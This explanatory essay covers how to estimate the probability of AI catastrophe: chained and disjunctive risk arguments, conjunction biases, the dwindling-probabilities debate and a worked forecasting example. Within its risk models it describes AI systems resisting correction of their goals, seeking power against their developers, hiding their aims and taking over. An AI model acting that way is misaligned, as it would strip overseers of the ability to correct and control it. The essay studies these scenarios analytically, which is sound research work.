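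The protection that multiple safeguards provide can depend heavily on whether their failures are correlated. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. They compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many share ways of failing, though with notable variation.

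One route to survival can also block another. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a safeguard stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Since no disaster happens, nobody bans the research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same safeguard and destroys humanity. Grossi describes the opposite problem, where a ban cuts off funding for research but somebody builds powerful AI anyway, and the methods for controlling it are out of date.

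There may also be ways to survive that aren't on the list. Leonard Dung's *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* gives the example of many superhuman AI systems, perhaps all misaligned, that keep each other in check. Leaving out a way to survive makes the risk look too high, so a list of survival stories gives an upper bound. A list of routes to catastrophe gives a lower bound, because leaving one out makes the risk look too low. Dung therefore suggests using both kinds of list. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

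Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add a fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. Once you have considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, your friend is unlikely to stay away for some other reason. But people know from experience why guests miss parties, and nobody has seen a civilisation get through the arrival of powerful AI.

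Adding a story called "something else" doesn't solve this. Grossi points out that giving it a 50% chance cuts the 6.25% to 3.1%, but if you then split it into four stories with a 50% chance each, the result is 0.4%.

The upper bound also holds only if the probabilities are right. Someone who gives each survival story 50% when the evidence supports 10% will get a risk estimate that is much too low, even if the list is missing a story or two. In Carlsmith's argument, hedging on the probabilities and missing routes to catastrophe both lower the estimate. With survival stories, hedging lowers the estimate but missing stories raise it, so it's harder to tell whether the result is too high or too low.

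### A model with both kinds of chain

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) use a four-factor model. Here "doom" means human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

- p₁ is the probability that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people arrives within some chosen period.
- p₂ is the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions, whether by force or because people hand them over.
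- p₃ is the probability that an AI that has taken over is misaligned.
- p₄ is the probability that an AI that starts out aligned is not corrigible, meaning that it can't correct its goals when circumstances change or people learn something new.

There are two routes to doom, so

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If every factor is 50%, the probability of doom is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. The first two factors work like Carlsmith's steps, because doom requires both. After a takeover, however, survival requires the AI to be both aligned and corrigible, so doom follows if either condition fails.

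In this model, the probability of doom depends heavily on whether a factor is listed as a requirement for doom or for survival. Adding a fifth factor, also at 50%, halves the total to 9.4% if doom requires it, but raises the total to 21.9% if survival after a takeover requires it.

Growiec and Prettner then choose values that roughly reproduce the published estimates of some well-known people. They warn readers not to attribute these values, which are their own illustrations, to the people named.

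| Whose total the values imitate | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Model's total | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 95% | 100% | 100% | – | 95% | >95% |
| Dan Hendrycks, AI safety researcher | 90% | 95% | 90% | 90% | 85% | >80% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 73% | 70% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 48% | 50% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 20% |
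| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 10–20% |
| Superforecasters | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| Yann LeCun | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | <0.01% |

The superforecasters' row shows why the warning matters. It lists their chance of transformative AI as 20%, but the skeptics in the eight-week debate, most of whom were superforecasters, put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90%. The definitions differ somewhat, but using 90% for p₁ and about 2% for p₂ also gives 0.38%. Their doubt would then be about the takeover, which is the more natural guess.

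The model also treats any takeover by a misaligned AI as fatal, although, as Thorstad argued, misalignment comes in degrees. The fourth factor may be partly optional too. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI to resist changes to its goals, because a change would interfere with what it currently wants. But an AI that wanted people to flourish would have good reason to correct a mistaken belief about what helps them, and would resist correction only if the mistake were in the goal itself.

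### Adding up routes to disaster

The reverse form of the multiple-stage fallacy is to list many routes to an outcome, give each a slightly inflated probability, and get a total that is far too high. Suppose someone lists ten ways AI could destroy humanity and gives each a 10% chance. Adding the probabilities gives 100%. If the ten ways are independent, the chance of at least one happening is 65%. If they are ten descriptions of the same danger, it could be as low as 10%.

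One participant in a discussion of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list on LessWrong, made a similar point about evidence. A person can't work out how much each argument should raise their estimate and then combine the increases as if the arguments were independent, because they aren't. People seldom do this calculation explicitly. More often they call the case for doom disjunctive and leave the listener to imagine a high total probability.

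Having many routes can still be a good reason for confidence. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from Soares's institute, MIRI, argues that AI has several advantages over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, and that any one of these advantages would let it quickly outperform people in science. If so, people would be little safer if AI lacked one of them. But a single objection can weaken several routes at once. If slow experiments hold science back, speed and mathematical ability both help less.

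### Which steps are really required

One test of whether a step is required is whether the outcome could still happen if that step failed. By this test, Timelines and Disempowerment are required for the kind of catastrophe Carlsmith describes, because AI can't permanently take control if nobody can build it or if people stay in charge. Incentives is closer to optional, for the reasons Carlsmith gave.

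Within individual steps, the structure is often reversed. One careless developer could be enough to release a dangerous APS system, so preventing a release requires every developer to be careful. The dangerous system then has to get past several defences, any one of which might stop it.

Most of Soares's conditions are not strictly required for survival. If a company leaks its technology, its rivals might still be careful with it, and Soares says that a good enough technical solution could make up for a badly run organisation. One commenter said that the list leaves out slower progress and a huge effort after a warning. Soares mostly describes one route, in which somebody builds an aligned AI and uses it to make the world safe.

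That route fits inside the alignment story. If, for illustration, each of his three headings has a 50% chance, the route has a 12.5% chance. If it were the only way to survive, the chance of catastrophe would be 87.5%. Adding a 10% chance of survival through a technical plateau, 20% through a ban and 30% through oversight, each assuming that the stories before it have failed, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 44%. Soares would presumably give the other routes much lower chances.

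Which list fits better depends largely on what happens when the first dangerous systems try to take control. If even one of them would win, people have to prevent every attempt, so survival depends on a long series of successes. If the early ones would lose, a catastrophe would require several more stages, and people have a chance to learn from each failure. A person therefore needs a view on Disempowerment before choosing between the lists.

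## How to judge a long chain of reasoning

Multiplying many tentative probability estimates can make a real danger look negligible. People also make the opposite mistake and accept a conclusion because every step towards it sounds plausible.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found this second mistake among professionals. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two countries would suspend relations.

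The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the suspension together with the invasion. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. Judging the combination more likely is called the conjunction fallacy, and it also seemed to affect answers to the AI Impacts survey.

None of the forecasters contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version of the question. The invasion probably gave the second group a reason for the break that the first group hadn't thought of. Tversky and Kahneman also suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that the first estimate, which is higher, then raises the second.

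The size of the effect varies a lot. The difference was smaller when the same forecasters gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices. Costello and Watts (2017) report in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* that people hardly ever commit the fallacy for some events and commit it at least 80% of the time for others. So detail doesn't always mislead people, but it is a poor reason to believe an argument.

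*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests counting the details that a futurist adds to a prediction. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, has many, including corporate espionage. The full story is almost sure to be wrong somewhere, and a reader persuaded by its vividness will be too confident. But its warning could still be right if some details are wrong, because AI could take over without any espionage. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios are useful for showing that an outcome is possible, but they object to using them as the main way to judge how probable it is.

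People also misjudge the odds of combined events when they know the exact odds of each one. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between bets. One bet was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, and another was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning that bet was only 48% (0.9⁷). Most also preferred the 50% bet to a bet on getting at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. They seem to have started from the 90% or the 10% and not adjusted far enough. Practice may not correct this. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that more experience with the separate events made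 people's estimates track the true values better, but the estimates were still too high.

This bias can favor either side of the argument about AI. Someone who lists the steps to catastrophe and then guesses the chance that all of them will happen will probably guess too high. Someone who pictures Lifland's ten careful developers will probably underestimate the chance that at least one of them releases a dangerous system.

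### The exact limits

Suppose an argument has five steps and each has a 90% chance of being true. Out of 1,000 possible futures, each step fails in 100. In the worst case, the failures all fall in different futures, so some step fails in 500 of them and all five steps hold in the other 500. In general, if a step's doubt is its chance of being false, then

P(all steps hold) ≥ 1 − (sum of the steps' doubts)

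If an argument has five independent steps, each with a 90% chance of holding, the probability that they all hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the steps instead all fail in the same cases, that probability is 90%, the highest possible.

| Chance of each of five steps | All five hold, at least | If independent | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
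| 99% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

The limits matter when someone has rated each step on its own. If the 90% figures are conditional probabilities, each assuming the earlier steps, multiplying them gives the probability of the whole chain, 59%, however closely the steps are connected. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so he can multiply them even though his premises aren't independent.

The number of steps in an argument matters less than the total doubt across them. If ten steps each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is at least 90%, whereas with two steps at 50% each, the chance that both are true could be as low as zero.

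A conclusion can also be true when the argument for it fails:

P(conclusion) = P(chain holds) + P(chain fails) × P(conclusion, if the chain fails)

If the chain has a 5% chance of holding, and the conclusion has a 2% chance of coming true some other way if the chain fails, the conclusion's total probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9%. The other routes make up more of the total when the chain is weak. If a skeptic shows that the chain has only a 0.1% chance of holding, the total is still 2.1%. To get it much lower, the skeptic also has to argue against the other routes.

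### Dwindling probabilities

Philosophers of religion argued about the same arithmetic long before Carlsmith wrote his report. In *Why Necessary?*, part of his book *Warranted Christian Belief*, Plantinga (2000) gives the example of a party. Paul has a 90% chance of being there, and Eleonore has a 90% chance of being there if he is, so her chance is at least 81%. Vonnie has an 80% chance of coming if Eleonore does, and Jim has a 95% chance if Vonnie does, so Jim's chance is at least 62%. Plantinga writes "at least" because the later guests might come even if the earlier ones don't.

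Plantinga then applied this to a historical argument for Christianity, based on one by the philosopher Richard Swinburne. The argument requires that God exists and wants to reveal something to people, that Jesus taught roughly the right things and rose from the dead, and that God thereby endorsed what Christians now believe. Plantinga gave the steps probabilities he thought were generous, mostly around 80% or 90%. They multiply to about 35%, as Swinburne (2004) notes in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*. Plantinga's point was that you can't show a step to be probable and then carry on as if you knew it was true.

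Portugal (2012), in *Plantinga and the Bayesian Justification of Beliefs*, seems to make this mistake while criticising Plantinga. Portugal imagines a skeptic who gives Christianity a 10% chance, then raises that to 45%, 81% and 91% by taking the first three steps as evidence, one at a time. But the 91% applies only if the skeptic has learned that God exists and wants to reveal something, and that Jesus taught the right things. The argument has to establish these claims, and until the skeptic learns that they are true, the figure stays at 10%. Someone could make the same mistake about AI by arguing that misaligned AI is likely, then treating it as a fact and reporting only the risk from that point on.

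The best-known objection is in Timothy McGrew's *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004). Craig explains in *Problem of dwindling probabilities* that McGrew objected to Plantinga keeping the evidence fixed while adding claims. The first step's probability is based on general evidence, such as the origin of the universe. Evidence about the resurrection is added later and can raise the probability of every step at once.

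Suppose you give Paul a 50% chance of being at the party and Eleonore a 20% chance if he is, so there is a 10% chance that both are there. Then you see a blurry photo that seems to show them together, and you think such a photo is 36 times as likely to exist if both are there as if they aren't both there. The chance that both are there rises to 3.6 / (3.6 + 0.9), or 80%, and the chance that Paul is there rises to 89%. Both being there is still less probable than Paul being there, as it must be, but it is now more probable than Paul being there was before you saw the photo.

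People routinely accept a conclusion without first estimating the probability of each claim it depends on. In *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (2018), Lydia McGrew describes a woman who has never heard of Croatia and gets a friendly email from a Croatian who is interested in philosophy. She doesn't first have to work out how likely it is that Croatians exist. Craig's example is Cygnus X-1, an object in space that most astronomers think is a black hole. That conclusion depends on at least six claims. If each of six claims had a probability of 90%, multiplying them would give only 53%, but astronomers are much more confident than that.

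Swinburne adds that later steps can be nearly certain when they fit well with the earlier ones. If you check 90 widgets out of 100 and all are red, you might reasonably be 90% sure that the other ten are red. That means each of the ten has, on average, about a 99% chance of being red, given that the ones before it were red.

According to Craig, Plantinga accepted McGrew's analysis and said he had only been criticising the way Swinburne first set out the argument. But in an earlier paper, *Is Christianity probable?*, Hasker (2002) had suggested that the problem was arguably still unsolved for Swinburne.

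McGrew's objection can save a long argument when there is strong evidence for its later steps, such as the X-rays astronomers have detected from Cygnus X-1. The AI incidents of 2026 are evidence mainly about Alignment difficulty, and nobody has observed anything close to Disempowerment. Carlsmith's figures for the later steps therefore rest mostly on judgement, and for now his total does shrink with each step.

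How much that matters depends on what the final probability is used for. Plantinga was asking whether the evidence justified firm belief, and he thought that even 90% wasn't enough. In *Rationality and public evidence*, Plantinga (2001) gives the example of a forecast with a 90% chance of rain, which should lead you to believe that rain is very likely, not that it will rain. Swinburne thought that "quite a chance" could be enough to act on. The same reasoning applies to people who want to reduce the risk from AI, because a 5% chance of catastrophe is a good reason to take precautions even though it is a bad reason to believe the catastrophe will happen. Dwindling probabilities are therefore a better objection to being sure of doom than to taking precautions.

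### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can estimate a risk from how often something has happened before, or from a well-tested theory. For asteroids, scientists can do both, by counting craters and calculating orbits. Neither method is available for extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a government should use that judgement to justify restrictive laws.

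The estimates are unreliable. The two sides of the eight-week debate stayed far apart, and small changes to a question sometimes changed the answer a lot. It is also very hard to tell who is good at estimating small risks. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred unrelated disasters and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none happens, that result favours the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to one (0.999¹⁰⁰ / 0.99¹⁰⁰), although their estimates differ tenfold.

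But governments still have to decide what to do, and any decision relies on some view of the risk. Suppose outside tests of AI models are worth requiring if the risk is above 0.1%, and a ten-year stop to development only if the risk is above 5%. Officials who think the risk is between 1% and 10% can require the tests without settling on a number, but they need a narrower estimate to decide on the stop. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, so their objection is strongest against expensive measures that are justified only if the high estimates are right.

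Leaving out the numbers doesn't make a judgement more reliable. When Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI doesn't seem particularly hard, they are still making a forecast, and without a number it is difficult to tell whether they disagree with someone who puts the risk at 1%.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests giving other numbers alongside a single probability of catastrophe. The paper comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Lohn objects that a single probability mixes up randomness, such as which side of a die comes up, with ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the sides.

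In his main example, you are about to roll a die but have seen only three of its six sides. One has a star and two are blank. You could describe the chance of rolling a star in three ways:

- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence in favour. You know of one star, so it is 1/6, or 17%.
- *Plausibility* is what remains after you remove the evidence against. Only two sides are definitely not stars, so it is 4/6, or 67%.
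- *Probability* here is 1/3, or 33%, if you assume that the hidden sides are like the ones you have seen.

Lohn writes the evidence as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I, so the gap between them is your ignorance. He calculates probability as C / (C + N).

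The same probability can therefore describe very different states of knowledge. Someone who puts AI catastrophe at 25% might have C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, with no ignorance, or C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, with the remaining 0.996 being ignorance. Lohn also shows that a skeptic at 0.1% and a concerned expert at 25% could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. They would then differ only on the strength of the case against it. He doesn't think this describes the real groups in the eight-week debate very well, since their arguments suggest that they also disagree about the case for it.

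It would be useful to know how much evidence an expert's estimate rests on. If two people both say 5%, the one with very little evidence should change their estimate more when new evidence arrives. But the method has trouble combining people's views. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If each is ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If they are instead 85% and 80% certain of safety, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules is used. Lohn calls these varied results an important shortcoming, and he admits that people may be no better at estimating Belief than probability.

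The best argument for a single number is that people have to act. Suppose a bet costs $1 and pays $4 if the die shows a star. With a probability of 1/3, the bet is worth $1.33 on average, so you should take it. At the Belief of 1/6 it is worth only $0.67, and at the Plausibility of 4/6 it is worth $2.67. You can't use the range to decide whether to bet until you choose how much weight to give each end, and doing that brings you close to a single probability again.

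Plausibility is especially hard to use by itself. Nearly any strange new danger has a Plausibility close to 100% before anyone has studied it, so a government couldn't use Plausibility to choose which dangers to spend money on. Lohn's method also doesn't avoid the problem of long arguments. The conjunction rule applies to Belief as well, so adding another condition can't raise it, as Tversky and Kahneman point out.

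Lohn would still have experts give probabilities, but he recommends also asking them how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. That seems sensible and takes little extra effort. A policymaker can use the probability to make a decision and the other two answers to judge how soon to revisit that decision.

### Checking an invented estimate

Breaking a problem into parts doesn't always help. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong found that people estimated extreme and uncertain quantities better when they broke them into parts and multiplied, but that this often made their estimates of other quantities worse. The risk from AI is uncertain, but the study tested quantities with known answers, so it gives only weak support for using the same method on a catastrophe that has never happened.

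Suppose an invented forecaster called Nora wants to estimate the chance that AI permanently takes control from people by 2100. Before doing any arithmetic, she writes down a direct estimate of 10%. Then she lists five steps:

1. Companies build AI systems that plan better than people do (80%).
2. One company gets far ahead of its rivals (50%).
3. At least one developer releases a system that seeks power against the developer's wishes (40%).
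4. People fail to stop it while the damage is still small (30%).
5. It takes permanent control, alone or with other systems (20%).

These multiply to about 1%, a tenth of her direct estimate.

She first checks that each step is required. The second isn't, because AI could take over in a world with many evenly matched companies. Without it, the product is 1.9%. She also looks for missing required steps, which would lower the total, and finds none. This check follows from what the product means, so it needs no experimental support, but people do need to see the structure. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of those playing for real money bet on a sequence of die rolls that could win only if a shorter sequence on offer also won. When other students saw the arguments for both choices written out, 76% picked the correct argument. A similar explanation worked much less well on a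 question about a woman's job and politics.

Next, Nora imagines that the earlier steps have happened. She had chosen 30% for the fourth step while thinking about today's companies. If a developer has already released a power-seeking system, people have probably been careless or the system is good at hiding its aims, so she raises the figure to 50%. She raises the last step only from 20% to 25%, because governments would be alarmed by then and fighting back. The product is now 4%. The chain rule requires her to estimate each step this way, but there is little evidence on how well anyone can. Kaufman, who defended the method, found it really hard.

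She then lists what has to go right instead. She expects five leading developers, and thinks each has an 85% chance of never releasing a power-seeking system, assuming the others haven't. All five succeed with probability 0.85⁵, or 44%, so there is a 56% chance that at least one fails. But she gave that same event 40% in her third step, so her estimates are inconsistent. She reconsiders and settles on 50%, which raises the product to 5%. This check is worth making because Bar-Hillel's experiments suggest that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen.

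Nora also has to allow for other routes to catastrophe. For example, people might gradually hand over so many decisions that they can't take them back, even though no system ever sought power. She gives all such routes together a 2% chance in the 95% of futures where her chain fails. She estimates them together because listing many routes and giving each a small probability could easily make the total too high.

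| After this check | Estimate |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 1.0% |
| Removing the step that isn't required | 1.9% |
| Assuming the earlier steps have happened | 4.0% |
| Splitting the outcome both ways | 5.0% |
| Adding other routes | 6.9% |

Nora's corrections all raised the estimate because of the mistakes she happened to make. If she had left out a required step, or given high numbers because she had just read a frightening story, correcting those mistakes would have lowered it.

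Her direct estimate is still higher, at 10%, and she should find out why rather than average the two. If she has in mind a route to catastrophe that she hasn't listed, she should add it. If the 10% comes from one vivid scenario, she should trust it less. Comparing two such estimates can reveal a mistake, as it probably did with the superforecasters who misread the questions, but nobody has shown that it makes forecasts of this kind more accurate.

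Finally, she looks for the step that could change her answer most. Doubling any step's figure doubles the product, so a step's influence depends on how far its figure could reasonably move. For each step, she writes down the range she finds believable and recalculates the product across that range, leaving the other steps unchanged.

| Step | Her figure | Believable range | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
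| Companies build such systems | 80% | 60–95% | 5.7–7.8% |
| A developer releases one that seeks power | 50% | 30–70% | 4.9–8.9% |
| People fail to stop it early | 50% | 40–70% | 5.9–8.9% |
| It takes permanent control | 25% | 5–60% | 3.0–13.8% |

Reading more forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive would change Nora's total by only about a percentage point. She would learn more by finding out how long AI systems could keep running if people cut off their electricity and chip supply.
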